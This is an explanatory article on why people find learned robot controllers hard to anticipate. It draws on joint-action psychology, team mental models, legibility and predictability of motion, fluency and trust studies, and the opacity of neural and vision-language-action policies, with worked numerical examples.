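# Why people find learned robot controllers hard to predict, and what this means for working with robots

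## What do people need to know about each other to work together?

A robot's controller is the software that turns its sensor readings into movements. For most of the history of robotics, engineers wrote the controller's rules by hand. Many newer robots instead use a learned controller, a neural network that acquired its behaviour from demonstrations or from trial and error. Learned controllers suit tasks that are hard to program, but people who work beside these robots often cannot tell what the robots will do next. Research on this problem draws on the psychology of people acting together, studies of teams in cockpits and control rooms, and robotics.

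Suppose a woman is assembling a chair with a robot arm that fetches parts and holds them in place while she drives the screws. Before she reaches for anything, she needs some idea of which leg the arm will take. She also needs to know roughly what path the gripper will follow, so that she can keep her forearm out of its way, and when it will arrive, so that she can get her screwdriver out of the hole in time. If a leg slips, the arm might freeze, let go, or lunge after it, and she needs to know which. The arm could finish every chair it starts and she still might not be able to predict any of these things.

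### How people anticipate one another

Two people would manage the same chair with hardly a word. Psychologists call this joint action, which *Joint action* (Sebanz, Bekkering and Knoblich, 2006) defines as people coordinating their actions in space and time to change their surroundings. The paper proposes that it depends on three abilities. Partners have to share representations, meaning a common picture of the objects and the task. They have to predict each other's actions. They also have to combine the predicted effects of their own and their partner's actions, since the movement of a table carried by two people depends on both of them.

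People working together need to predict each other because reacting is too slow. Sebanz and Knoblich (2009), in *Prediction in Joint Action*, point out that people who only reacted to what they saw could never pass a ball smoothly or lift a loaded tray together, since they often have a few hundred milliseconds or less. Each person has to predict what the partner will do, when, and where. Two people changing the sheets on a bed need to know whether the pillow or the blanket comes first (what), have to raise the blanket at the same moment (when), and do best if they hold opposite ends (where). The woman's questions about the chair leg, the arrival and the path fit the same scheme. Her question about the slipping leg is also a "what" question, but about a situation she may never have seen.

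One way people predict what a partner will do is by watching them. When somebody stacks blocks, an observer's eyes move to the next block before the hand gets there, just as they would if the observer were doing the stacking. Sebanz and Knoblich explain this by action simulation: people simulate the movements they see with the same motor system they use to move. In one study they cite, people watched video of the beginning of a dart throw and guessed where the dart would land. Their guesses were more accurate for their own throws than for a stranger's. If that account is right, simulation works best when the partner moves as the observer does, and it works less well for a robot arm with joints in unfamiliar places.

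People can also predict what a partner will do by knowing the partner's task. A pedestrian who sees a red light can predict that the cars will stop before any of them has slowed down. People seem to keep track of a partner's task even when it doesn't help them. In an experiment that Sebanz and Knoblich describe, two people sat side by side and watched pictures of a hand with a coloured ring on one finger. One pressed a key for red rings, the other for green. The finger pointed at one of them, and although its direction was irrelevant to the task, people responded faster when it pointed at themselves than at their neighbour. The effect disappeared when they did the same half of the task alone, so they had evidently kept the neighbour's part in mind. In further data, unpublished at the time, people paid no attention to the other's task when a machine controlled the other's actions. This evidence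 is thin and comes from key presses rather than shared physical work, but it suggests that people may not keep track of a machine's task unprompted, as they do with a person's.

It also helps partners to see or hear what the other is doing. Sebanz and colleagues review a study by Clark and Krych in which one person instructed another in building a Lego model. The pairs took longer and made more errors when the instructor could not see the builder's workspace. Sebanz and colleagues also describe a tracking game in which two people had to keep a circle on top of a moving dot. One controlled acceleration and the other braking, and neither could see the other. With practice the pairs became as good as single players who controlled both keys, but only if each key press made a tone, which told them when their partner had acted.

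Partners may not need to know everything about each other. In *Representing relations between individual contributions* (Friebe, Sebanz and Knoblich, 2026), pairs rotated blocks on a screen to make a pattern. Before each round, one cue could show whether the two partners would have to make the same move or different ones, and another could show a player's own move, the partner's move, or neither. The same-or-different cue helped only people who did not yet know their own move. When the cue about individual moves was right only 75% of the time, people were less inclined to work out their own move from the partner's. The samples were small (24 people in the first experiment), and the researchers caution that tightly synchronised work may be different. Still, the results suggest that people use knowledge of a partner when it helps them decide what to do themselves, and rely on it less when it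 is unreliable.

Something similar holds when the partner is a robot. In *Predictions and goals modulate use of partner's gaze during joint action*, Perez-Osorio, Wiese and colleagues (2026) had people sort colours with a humanoid robot whose gaze gave hints. The gaze was informative in 80% of trials for one group and at chance level for the other. Only the first group made fewer errors when the robot looked the right way than when it looked the wrong way, and only when the task was hard. So people can learn to use a machine's cues if the cues are informative.

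### Mental models and mutual predictability

Most of these experiments concern a single movement or key press. People who work together for weeks also build a mental model of each other, which they use to predict what the other will do. They do the same with robots. Serena Booth, a roboticist quoted in MIT's *How to help humans understand robots*, warns that people will build these models whether or not anyone helps them, that the models may be wrong, and that this can put people in serious danger. One source of error is analogy, because when a robot arm looks human but moves differently, people may still expect it to move like a human arm.

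In a team it also matters whether the members' models agree. Lim and Klein (2006), in *Team mental models*, describe team mental models as the members' shared and organised understanding of the important parts of their working environment. In theory, people with similar models can anticipate each other's responses when time is short and they have little chance to talk. *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance* (2000) reports a test of this with 56 pairs of undergraduates, who flew missions in a combat flight simulator on a personal computer. Each student judged alone how closely pairs of concepts were related, and the researchers computed how far the two partners' judgments converged, separately for concepts about the task and concepts about the team. Convergence of either kind was associated with better teamwork and performance afterwards. The researchers did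 not assign pairs to have similar or dissimilar models, so another factor, such as general ability, could have contributed to both the convergence and the better results.

There are now hundreds of studies of this kind, in settings from boardrooms to nuclear power plants. *Conditioning team cognition* (Niler, Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues, 2023) therefore assumes the basic link and examines when it is stronger or weaker.

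*Ten challenges for making automation a team player* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004), the best-known application of these ideas to machines, sets out four requirements for joint activity. The participants must agree to work together, usually without saying so. They must also be mutually predictable, be able to redirect each other when conditions change, and maintain common ground, which is the knowledge and assumptions they share. Predictability is required because people whose work is interdependent can plan their own actions only if they can foresee what the others will do. Skilled teams develop this predictability through long experience together. Organisations with high staff turnover lack that experience and use written procedures to compensate.

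An automated partner has to meet the same condition. Klein and colleagues pointed out that making a machine more adaptable may make it less predictable, and that a machine that keeps adjusting to its operator's style gives the operator less reason to adjust to the machine. Highly automated flight decks, for example, left airline pilots wondering what the automation was doing, why, and what it would do next. When ice builds up on one wing, the automation can correct for the uneven lift without any sign to the crew until it nears the limit of what it can correct. The crew then has to take over an aircraft that is already in trouble. The woman at the bench is in the same position if the arm silently tightens its grip on a leg that has begun to slip. Klein and colleagues argued from cases, not an experiment, and the automation they described followed rules that people had written.

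### Controllers, policies and networks

To see what she would need to know about a learned controller, it helps to have the engineers' vocabulary.

The robot's *state* at each moment, written s, is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, including the position of each chair leg, the friction of the gripper pads and where the woman's hands are. The robot never has the whole state, only an *observation*, which is the part its sensors capture, typically camera images and the angles of its own joints.

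A *policy* is the rule that the controller follows. It is usually written π(a|s), the probability of taking action a in state s, and MIT describes it as a mathematical function that assigns probabilities to the actions open to the robot. If all four legs lie on the bench, π might give 0.7 to reaching for the nearest one, 0.2 to reaching for the one behind it, and 0.1 to waiting. Someone who knew these probabilities and always predicted the most likely action would still be wrong three times in ten. Some policies give all the probability to one action, so anyone who knows the policy and the state could in principle predict the robot perfectly. Real controllers work from observations, so many robotics papers write π(a|o) instead.

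A *neural network* is a mathematical function made of many layers, each of which multiplies and adds the numbers from the layer before and passes the results on. The *weights* are the numbers the network multiplies by. Training adjusts the weights, which then hold the policy. No line among them corresponds to "take the nearest leg first", which is one reason people learn so little from reading them.

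Engineers train learned controllers in two main ways. In *imitation learning*, people demonstrate the task, often by steering the robot remotely, and the training procedure adjusts the network's weights until its outputs match what the demonstrators did in the same situations. In *reinforcement learning*, the robot, or a simulation of it, tries actions and receives a numerical reward for the results, and the procedure adjusts the weights towards behaviour that earns more total reward. A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) is a large network that takes camera images and a spoken or written instruction, such as "hand me the crossbar", and outputs robot movements. Engineers commonly train VLAs by imitation on large collections of demonstrations.

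### Predictability and legibility

In everyday speech, "predictable" can mean two different things, which *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes. If the woman knows that the arm is going for the left front leg, she expects a certain movement, and the arm's movement is *predictable* to the extent that it matches that expectation. If she doesn't know the goal, she has to guess it from what she has seen of the movement so far, and the movement is *legible* to the extent that it lets her guess correctly and early.

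For both, Dragan and colleagues assume an observer who expects efficient action. Let C(ξ) be the cost of a path ξ, for instance its length. The predictability of a path to a known goal then falls off exponentially with its cost. Written as a probability over all paths ξ′ from the start S to the goal G, it is

P(ξ | S, G) = exp(−β·C(ξ)) / Σ exp(−β·C(ξ′))

In *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves*, Fisac, Liu and colleagues (2018) use this form for whole plans and call β the rationality coefficient. The observer expects only the optimal path when β is very large, and considers every path about equally likely when β is near zero.

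Legibility turns the same model around by Bayes' rule. After the hand has moved from S to some point Q, the probability that the observer gives to goal G is

P(G | S→Q) ∝ P(G) · exp(−β·[C(S→Q) + V(Q→G)]) / exp(−β·V(S→G))

Here P(G) is how likely she thought the goal beforehand, C(S→Q) is the cost so far, and V is the least possible cost of getting from one point to another. The expression compares the path the robot seems to be on with the best path to G. If going through Q would be an inefficient way to reach G, then G is probably not the goal. The legibility of a movement is the average of this probability for the true goal over the movement's duration. Early moments get more weight because a correct guess is most useful when there is still time to act on it.

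### Two cups

The two measures can diverge even in a simple setting. A robot hand starts at the edge of a table. Two cups stand 24 cm ahead of it, one 10 cm to the left and the other 10 cm to the right, so each is 26 cm away. The robot is reaching for the right-hand cup. Cost is path length in centimetres, β is 0.2 per centimetre, and the observer initially thinks each cup is equally likely to be the target.

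The hand could move straight to the cup, a distance of 26 cm. Or it could bow outwards, going first to a point 10 cm to the right and 9 cm ahead, then straight forward to the cup, for a total of about 28.5 cm. For an observer who knows the goal, the bowed path has exp(−0.2 × 2.45), or about 0.61, times the weight of the straight one. If she considered only these two paths, she would expect the straight one with probability 0.62 and the bowed one with probability 0.38, so the straight path is more predictable.

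Now suppose she doesn't know the goal. The cups are equally far from the start, so the legibility formula depends only on the hand's remaining distance to each cup. After 13 cm on the straight path, the hand is 13 cm from the right cup and 19.2 cm from the left, so the probability of "right" is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.2 × 6.2)), or 0.78. After 13 cm on the bowed path, the distances are 15.3 and 24.9 cm, and the probability is 0.87.

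| Distance the hand has travelled | Probability of "right cup", straight path | Probability of "right cup", bowed path |
|---|---|---|
| 6.5 cm | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| 13 cm | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| 19.5 cm | 0.92 | 0.93 |

With the three readings weighted 3, 2 and 1 to favour the early ones, the straight path scores 0.72 for legibility and the bowed path 0.80. The bowed path is two and a half centimetres longer and somewhat less predictable. Its advantage comes almost entirely in the first half of the movement, when the observer could still move her hand out of the way. Dragan and colleagues report that their experiments confirmed that predictability and legibility can contradict each other.

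Exaggerating the movement further soon adds little legibility. If the hand swings out to a point 20 cm to the right before turning towards the cup, the path grows to 40 cm and its weight falls to 6% of the straight path's, while the reading at 13 cm rises only from 0.87 to 0.88. Someone watching would probably wonder whether the robot was going for either cup. A planner that maximises legibility therefore needs a limit on how far it may stray from the expected path, and Dragan and Srinivasa use constrained optimisation to plan movements within such a limit.

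The woman knows the goal is a chair, but she also needs to foresee the order of the steps, not just the path of one leg. Fisac and colleagues call a plan t-predictable if an observer who knows the overall goal and has seen the first t actions can infer the rest. In their example, a robot has to visit five targets. The shortest route begins at target 5, which makes 4 the obvious next stop but leaves the order of 1, 2 and 3 unclear. If the robot begins at target 1, slightly out of its way, the rest of the sequence is almost certainly 2, 3, 4, 5. In their in-person study, people did better at a shared task with a robot that planned this way than with one that took the shortest route.

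All three measures depend on the cost C, and on the observer assuming roughly the same C that the robot uses. This agreement is easy to get with a planner that minimises path length, since an engineer wrote C down and most people expect short paths anyway. A controller trained by imitation copies the movements in its demonstrations, including any detours and hesitations, and nobody has to write down a C for it. The formulas can still be used to score its movements from the outside, but they don't let the woman at the bench predict which movement is coming.

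## Does joint work suffer when a person cannot anticipate the robot?

Testing whether anticipation matters requires two robots that do the same job equally well and differ only in how easily a person can predict their movements. Two learned controllers would probably also differ in speed, success rate and much else, so the cleanest evidence comes from robots whose movements engineers planned with written formulas. A person who wrongly predicts such a robot's movements could lose time, come to trust the robot too little or too much, or get hit. Researchers have good evidence of lost time but much less evidence about injuries.

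### Three ways of reaching for a cup

In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015) had 18 people fill tea orders with a two-armed robot. The robot fetched a coloured cup, and the person gathered the ingredients that went with that colour. People could start gathering as soon as they could tell which cup the robot was reaching for.

Each participant did the task once with each of three kinds of movement. The predictable movement took an efficient path to the cup, and the legible one exaggerated its direction to show which cup it was heading for. The third, called functional, came from a standard planner that samples arm positions at random until it finds a collision-free route to the cup, which may be indirect.

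All the movements took the same amount of time, and the cups came in the same sequence in every test round. Participants knew only that they were trying three "programs". The main measurements came from the third of four orders, when the two possible cups were close together and far from the robot.

Participants recognised the right cup soonest with the legible movement and latest with the functional one. Legible movement cut recognition time by a third compared with predictable movement, and 17 of the 18 people were faster with it. It gave no advantage on the first order, where the cups stood far apart.

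The whole task also took longer with functional movement than with predictable movement. Although 15 people finished sooner with legible movement, it did not significantly reduce the total time any further. Video recordings showed that this was because some people guessed the cup early, then looked back at the robot to make sure, and lost part of the time they had gained.

One man noticed that the cups always came in the same order. By his last round, when the robot used the functional movement, he knew almost at once which cup it was reaching for, and its wandering path hardly delayed him. He is only one person, but his result is what one would expect if the delay came from having to guess the goal.

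The harm from functional movement is probably exaggerated, though, because the researchers generated several functional paths for each reach and used the least legible one. Their result shows how much harm a misleading movement can do, but an average path from the same planner might do less. The comparison between predictable and legible movement doesn't have this problem, and the difference was smaller there.

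Participants tended to rate the legible movement as *more* predictable than the predictable one. But when 16 other people imagined how the robot would reach and then watched videos of both movements, they chose the predictable movement as closer to what they had imagined about 70% of the time. Dragan and colleagues suggest that when people find a movement easy to work with, they come to believe they had expected it. If so, asking workers after a shift whether the robot moved as they expected is a poor test of whether they could have predicted it.

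### Foreseeing the order of the steps

In the tea task people had to guess a single goal. The woman building the chair already knows the goal, so the t-predictability of the arm's plan matters more to her. For a plan with actions a₁ to a_T, a starting state S and a known goal G, Fisac and colleagues write it as

P_t = P(a_{t+1}, …, a_T | S, G, a₁, …, a_t)

The formula for P_t assumes, like the path formula, that the observer expects low-cost plans. P_t, the probability the observer gives to the actual remainder of the plan, is exp(−β·c) for that remainder divided by the sum of the same expression over every possible remainder, where c is a remainder's cost. Suppose β is 1 per metre and, after its first stop, a robot could finish by a route of 10 or 10.5 metres. An observer would give the shorter route a probability of only 0.62. If the routes were 10 and 14 metres, the probability would be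 0.98. A t-predictable planner therefore looks for opening moves that leave only one low-cost way to finish.

In an online experiment, 200 people watched robots visit targets on a screen and predicted the rest of each route after seeing none, one or two of the stops. The model's probabilities correlated at 0.87 with how often people were right. People generally predicted best when the route had been planned for the number of stops they actually saw. However, when a route was planned to be clear after two stops, the first two moves could look senseless. Some participants found them confusing or frustrating, and even people who had seen both moves didn't prefer this robot to the one whose route was planned to be clear after one stop.

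The researchers then tested the one-stop planner in person with 14 participants. An autonomous robot drove to five targets projected on the floor. Each participant used a phone to steer a small toy robot, and had to switch off a sensor at each of the third, fourth and fifth targets before the larger robot arrived. The round failed if the larger robot reached a sensor that was still on. Participants played four rounds with a robot that took the shortest route and four with the one-stop planner. They completed significantly more rounds and predicted the order of the targets more accurately with the one-stop planner, and 12 of the 14 preferred it.

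In this study, people who guessed wrongly could fail the task, whereas in the tea study they were only late. The layouts came from a set the researchers had picked for large theoretical gains, so the benefit in ordinary tasks may be smaller. The participants also worked through a toy robot and never had their own hands in the way.

### Measuring fluency

Roboticists call well-timed joint work *fluent*. *Analyzing the Fluency of Human-Robot Interactions* (Weiss, Jacotin and colleagues, 2023) describes four measures of fluency introduced by the roboticist Guy Hoffman. *Cyber-Physical Testbed for Human-Robot Collaborative Task Planning and Execution* (2019) expresses each as a share of total task time. Human idle time and robot idle time are the shares in which each partner does nothing, and concurrent activity is the share in which both are working. Functional delay is the gap between the end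 of one partner's action and the start of the other's, and it is negative if the second partner starts before the first has finished.

Suppose the arm takes 20 seconds to bring a chair leg, and the woman's work on that leg takes 37 seconds. The arm sets off for the next leg 17 seconds after she starts, so it arrives just as she finishes. She might wait until the arm has stopped and begin three seconds later. Or she might recognise eight seconds into the arm's trip which leg is coming, and start lining up the right hole and screws.

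| | She waits for the arm to stop | She recognises the leg early |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | 60 s | 45 s |
| Human idle time | 38% | 18% |
| Robot idle time | 33% | 11% |
| Concurrent activity | 33% | 71% |
| Functional delay | 5% | −27% |

In this example all four measures improve because she anticipated the arm, but in real studies they also change for other reasons. *Grip-that-there* (2021), a comparison of ways to divide work between a person and a robot, found more concurrent activity when the partners' steps depended on each other, although such tasks ought to involve more waiting. The researchers thought this was probably because the robot was slow. The robot in the tea study was also slow, so concurrent activity there equalled the time people took to gather ingredients. In *A Modular Framework for Flexible Planning in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024), the robot was idle for 31%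 of the assembly time, but that figure included time spent on perception and waiting for the person to finish a step.

Researchers also sometimes define the measures differently. *Intuitive and Efficient Human-robot Collaboration via Real-time Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2022) defines functional delay as the time the robot takes to start reaching after the person has finished, so the woman's three seconds of hesitation would not count towards it.

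It is also unclear how well the measures match people's own sense of fluency. Hoffman had people watch a simulated team, and they judged it more fluent when the human had more idle time, perhaps because the human could rest. Weiss and colleagues showed videos of a real robot and a person to about 50 people per measure, and found that human idle time made no difference to most ratings. Their clearest finding was that viewers rated the team as more fluent when concurrent activity was higher and the partners spent less time idle together. *Physiological Indicators of Fluency and Engagement during Sequential and Simultaneous Modes* (2023), in which 24 people sorted materials with a robot themselves, attributes the higher fluency ratings for simultaneous work mainly to less human idle time. The results may differ because watching somebody wait feels different from waiting.

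The ratings often come from a questionnaire by Hoffman. *Fluency in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024), an expert review of the questionnaire in the HRI Scale Database, found tests of its reliability and validity but no test of whether its questions group into the qualities they are supposed to measure (its factor structure).

None of this measures anticipation directly. One could stop the robot halfway through a movement and ask people what it will do next. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) avoided this in its study with a real arm because sudden stops would disrupt the work and could endanger participants. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) proposes a score that needs no interruption. It is the average log-probability per step that a model of human expectations gives to the robot's completed movement. The score's accuracy is limited by how well that model captures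 what people expect.

### Too little trust and too much

A person's trust in a robot is *calibrated* if it matches how far she can rely on the robot for the task. If she trusts it too little, she keeps checking a gripper that would have held, and if she trusts it too much, she leans on a part that the gripper is about to release.

*Human Factors Considerations and Metrics in Shared Space Human-Robot Collaboration*, a systematic review, reports that people can trust a robot less or become more anxious when it is unpredictable. It also warns against simply trying to raise trust, since both very high and very low trust can lead to unwanted behaviour.

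The tea study shows signs of both errors. Participants trusted the robot less when it moved functionally, although it fetched the same cups in the same time. Some of that distrust was reasonable, because they found the robot harder to work with. But a few people read intelligence into the random path, saying the robot was searching or had tricked them, and a couple rated the functional program the most intelligent of the three. Most people also kept working while the arm moved erratically beside them, and Dragan and colleagues think the laboratory setting may have made them overtrust it. So movement that people can't anticipate doesn't reliably make them cautious.

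People may remain uncomfortable around an unpredictable robot even after repeated encounters. Rocking Robots' *Unpredictable robot movements lead to human discomfort*, a trade-news report, describes two experiments in which people repeatedly encountered a moving robot. Their physical signs of arousal faded when it moved simply and steadily. When it stopped and restarted unexpectedly, people reported more discomfort, and their reactions did not fade. Stop-and-go movement also differs from smooth movement in ways other than predictability, so surprise may not fully explain the result.

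By contrast, in *Safe, Fluent and Acceptable Motion Generation and Execution for Human–Robot Interaction* (2026), neither the robot's speed profile nor its distance had a significant effect on how demanding people found the work. The researchers consider this consistent with the idea that such variations demand little extra effort from people as long as the interaction stays predictable. But they did not vary predictability, so the study can't confirm this idea.

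### Risk of contact

A person who misjudges a robot arm's path may put her hand where the arm is going. If the arm surprises her, she may also flinch into its path. *Expectable Motion Unit* (2021) treats such involuntary movements as a hazard in themselves. In its validation experiment, the proposed safety method avoided them in five out of six cases.

Safety rules for shared workspaces don't rely on people anticipating the robot. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work near people, requires a separation distance that includes how far a person could move before the robot slows to a safe speed. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* explains that, if no sensor tracks the person's speed, the calculation assumes 1.6 metres per second at separations above half a metre and 2.0 metres per second below that. At the larger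 separations, a robot that needs 0.3 seconds to react must therefore allow 48 centimetres for the person's movement alone.

This protects people who guess wrongly, but it takes up space and causes interruptions whenever somebody comes too close. It helps little with the chair, because the woman has to work on a leg while the gripper holds it. Neither the tea study nor the toy robot study counted collisions with people. In the tea study, a few participants leaned back from the functional movement or reached around the arm in a curve, which suggests that they saw a risk. Still, the claim that poor anticipation leads to injuries rests mostly on reasoning.

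### When a transparent robot does worse

So far, robots that were easier to read have been better partners. In *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?*, Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey argue that this is not always true. They call a robot transparent if its actions reveal its hidden state, such as what it is able to do, and opaque if its actions leave a person with the same belief whatever that state is. The robot and the person share a goal, so the robot has no reason to deceive. It may still do better by staying opaque, because revealing its state can take time needed for the task.

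Their simplest example takes place on a line from 0 to 2. A person and a robot start at 0.6 and have five moves to reach a block. The near block, at 0, is worth one point and the far block, at 2, is worth two. The person can shift the pair by 0.2 per move and the robot by 0.1. A "capable" robot can move either way, but a "confused" one can only move towards the near block. The person thinks there is a 20% chance that the robot is capable.

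If the person heads for the far block throughout, the pair reaches it only when the robot is capable, and they score 0.4 points on average. Heading for the near block guarantees one point. Sagheb and colleagues calculate that both kinds of robot should go for the near block, so the person never learns which kind it is.

The result seems to depend on how fast the person learns. Someone who recognised the robot's type from its first move could step towards the far block, see what the robot did, and still reach the best available block in the remaining four moves. With the example's numbers, that would average 1.2 points. In the researchers' simulations, opaque behaviour was the best choice from fewer starting positions when people learned faster or the interaction lasted longer. In very short interactions, opaque behaviour was sometimes best even with an ideal learner.

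They also tested the idea with people. Online, 30 participants shared control of a simulated car for three moves at a time, and scored higher overall with the opaque robot. The advantage was significant for overtaking and turning but not for parking. In the laboratory, 13 people each built eight towers of six blocks with a robot arm that could lift either any block or only small ones. They identified the arm's type correctly 75% of the time when it was transparent and 48% of the time, no better than guessing, when it was opaque. They still scored higher with the opaque arm. People showed no clear preference between the transparent and opaque robots in either study.

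This is good evidence against making a robot reveal everything about itself, but it doesn't show that people work better with a robot they can't anticipate. The opaque arm picked the same block whatever its type, and Sagheb and colleagues suggest this consistency may have made it easier to predict. The transparent arm chose different blocks to show what it could lift, so people learned more about its abilities but may have been less sure of its next move.

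The scoring also favoured consistency. Matching the partner's block earned half a point and a mismatch lost half a point, while a taller block added only a tenth of a point. The transparent robot was at a further disadvantage because the researchers gave it a bonus for revealing its type that did not count towards the team's score.

What a person needs to know therefore depends on the job. If the woman is about to reach under the arm, its next movement matters more to her than its maximum load. If she will share the bench with it for months, she will probably want to know both, and a few revealing movements early on might be worthwhile. The simulations suggest this, but they covered at most 15 moves. In the tower study, people's scores did not change significantly between the first four towers and the last four with either robot.

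## Why can a person not read a learned controller?

A person can print every weight in a learned controller and still not know what the robot will do. This difficulty appears even in a network small enough to work through by hand.

### One job, two controllers

A robot arm stands beside a conveyor belt. It should inspect a part when the feed signal is on and the part is in reach, meaning within half a metre of the arm in either direction. Let x be the part's position along the belt in metres, with 0 directly in front of the arm and a sensor that covers −1 to 1. An engineer could write the controller like this:

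```
if feed_on and -0.5 < x < 0.5:
    inspect
else:
    wait
```

A small neural network can do the same job. Let f be 1 when the feed signal is on and 0 when it is off. The network computes three intermediate numbers and combines them into a score:

h₁ = max(0, 0.6f + 1.0x − 0.4)

h₂ = max(0, 0.7f − 1.5x − 0.4)

h₃ = max(0, 0.9f + 0.2x + 0.3)

score = −8h₁ − 4h₂ + 7h₃ − 3.5

The arm inspects if the score is above zero. Suppose the feed is on and a part lies at 0.3. Then h₁ is 0.6 + 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.5. The sum for h₂ is 0.7 − 0.45 − 0.4 = −0.15, so the max sets h₂ to 0. h₃ is 0.9 + 0.06 + 0.3 = 1.26. The score is −4 − 0 + 8.82 − 3.5 = 1.32, so the arm inspects.

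| Feed | Position x | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Score | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.26 | 1.32 | inspect |
| on | −0.3 | 0 | 0.75 | 1.14 | 1.48 | inspect |
| on | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0 | 1.32 | −0.66 | wait |
| off | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | −0.98 | wait |

The network and the program agree at every position the sensor covers. But the 0.5-metre limit is not one of the network's thirteen numbers, and none of the intermediate values represents "part in reach". For instance, h₁ is 0.5 for one part in reach, 0 for another, and 0.8 for a part out of reach. h₃ comes closest to a human concept, because it is much larger when the feed is on, but it also changes with the part's position. With the feed on, the right-hand limit of the arm's reach is the point where 3.3 − 6.6x equals zero, and that expression depends on nine of the thirteen numbers.

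This also makes the network awkward to edit. In the program, an engineer can extend the arm's reach by changing the two 0.5s, without changing anything else the arm does. In the network, raising the last number from −3.5 to −2.5 extends the reach to about 0.65 metres, but it also makes the arm inspect parts between about 0.29 and 0.42 metres away when the feed is off.

A person could still work out the rule from thirteen numbers by hand, using school algebra, but the networks that control current robots are much larger.

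### From thirteen numbers to two billion

*What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026) describes a VLA of a common research type. Its vision-language part has about two billion weights, and a second network of 28 layers, the *action expert*, produces the movements. A person reading one weight per second without stopping would need more than 60 years for the first part alone. The VLA also takes in images from several cameras. Each image is 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 150,528 numbers.

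*AdaVLA* (2026) describes the output of such a policy as an *action chunk*, a short sequence of future movements that the policy produces all at once. If a chunk has 50 steps and each step needs seven numbers, the network outputs 350 numbers.

Many current VLAs produce these numbers by *flow matching*, which turns random noise into a movement in small steps, as *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) explains. In training, engineers blend a demonstrated chunk with noise, and the network learns to estimate the direction from the noise to the demonstration. In use, the VLA starts from pure noise and repeatedly moves the numbers a small distance in the estimated direction. Suppose the estimates take one of the 350 numbers from 0.9 to 0.3 in ten equal steps. The number falls by 0.06 each time and reaches 0.6 after five steps.

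If the woman assembling the chair wanted to find the arm's plan, the finished chunk would be the best place to look. It gives the next movements exactly, and an engineer could draw them on a screen. But it covers only a short stretch of time, and it doesn't show which leg comes after this one or what the arm will do if the leg slips. The half-finished chunks don't help, because each is the same movement mixed with noise rather than an earlier stage of a plan.

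The network also usually has no separate part for each stage of the job. According to *PAMAE* (2026), standard flow-matching VLAs use one shared action expert for all low-level movement, so the same weights control reaching, gripping and letting go. *PAMAE* replaces the shared expert with several smaller ones and a router that chooses among them partly by the phase of the task. An engineer might be able to tell when the phase changes by watching the router, but the router is meant to make movement more reliable, and its choices need not match the steps a person would name.

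Some learned controllers also have no single point where the vision-language part must pass a conclusion, such as "now the left front leg", to the action expert. In the model in *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?*, the two parts have the same number of layers, and the action expert takes in information at every one. *Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA* (2026) connects its two halves through shared attention, which lets each half use the other's intermediate results. *AcrossWAM1.0* (2026) comes closer to having a plan, because it predicts what the cameras will see a little later and uses the prediction as a subgoal for the movement. But the prediction consists of visual tokens, which are lists of numbers that stand for parts of an image, and a person could not read those either.

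### What access to the code does not give

Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, argue that a controller may be hard to understand even if it uses ordinary conditional logic instead of a neural network. People and robots rarely have a common language for stating their intentions, so a co-worker might try reading the robot's control code. Hayes and Shah hold that there is "no guarantee" that the co-worker will gain any useful insight from the code, or be able to find the behaviour that matters for their shared work. They think the problem is worst when statistical methods produced the policy.

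The woman at the bench is probably not a programmer, and she would have to read the code while working with her hands. Hayes and Shah proposed a system that answers people's questions about the policy, and they demonstrated it on hand-written logic as well as neural networks.

They treat several obstacles as a single problem, but removing one can leave the others in place. One obstacle is that the controller may contain no human concepts. This is almost the only obstacle to reading the thirteen-number network.

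Another reason is how much a person must keep in mind at once. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, puts the limit at seven items, give or take two. Even a hand-written program could exceed that limit with a single condition that depends on twenty clearly named sensor readings.

Even a program with clear names and short conditions may have thousands of rules, and the woman needs only the few that apply when a leg slips out of the gripper. She could at least search the text for "slip". A network has no text to search, and the weights involved in that behaviour also affect others. Specialists have ways to narrow the search. For example, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) traces a robot's successes and failures to the demonstrations that influenced them, but that is a tool for the people who train the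 robot.

### Stepping through a model by hand

The standard test of whether a person can read a model is *simulatability*. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, suggests that to understand a model fully, a person should be able to take the inputs and parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. He admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but notes that human limits restrict how much people can disagree about it. A person with a pencil can finish one pass through the small network, which takes nine multiplications and nine additions, in a minute or two, but no one could work through a pass with two billion weights in a reasonable time.

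The small network is readable by this test, although "part in reach" appears nowhere in it. It lacks what Lipton calls *decomposability*, which requires every input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive explanation. The if-then program is both readable by this test and decomposable.

Simulatability can mean that a person can follow one decision or that they can take in the whole model. The difference is clearest for a *decision tree*, a chain of yes-or-no tests in which each answer leads to another test or to a final action, called a leaf. A balanced tree with 1,024 leaves contains 1,023 tests, but any one decision uses only ten of them. A person could check afterwards why the robot took an action and still have little idea what it would do in other situations. Lipton concludes that trees, rule lists and linear formulas are not inherently readable, and that a very deep tree may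 be less transparent than a compact network.

*Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) proposes that the largest model an ordinary person can grasp as a whole is a decision tree with two levels of tests and four leaves, or a linear formula with two variables. This is a judgement about what people can hold in mind, and a trained engineer would surely manage more. Still, it gives some idea of how far even a modest robot policy is from being readable at a glance.

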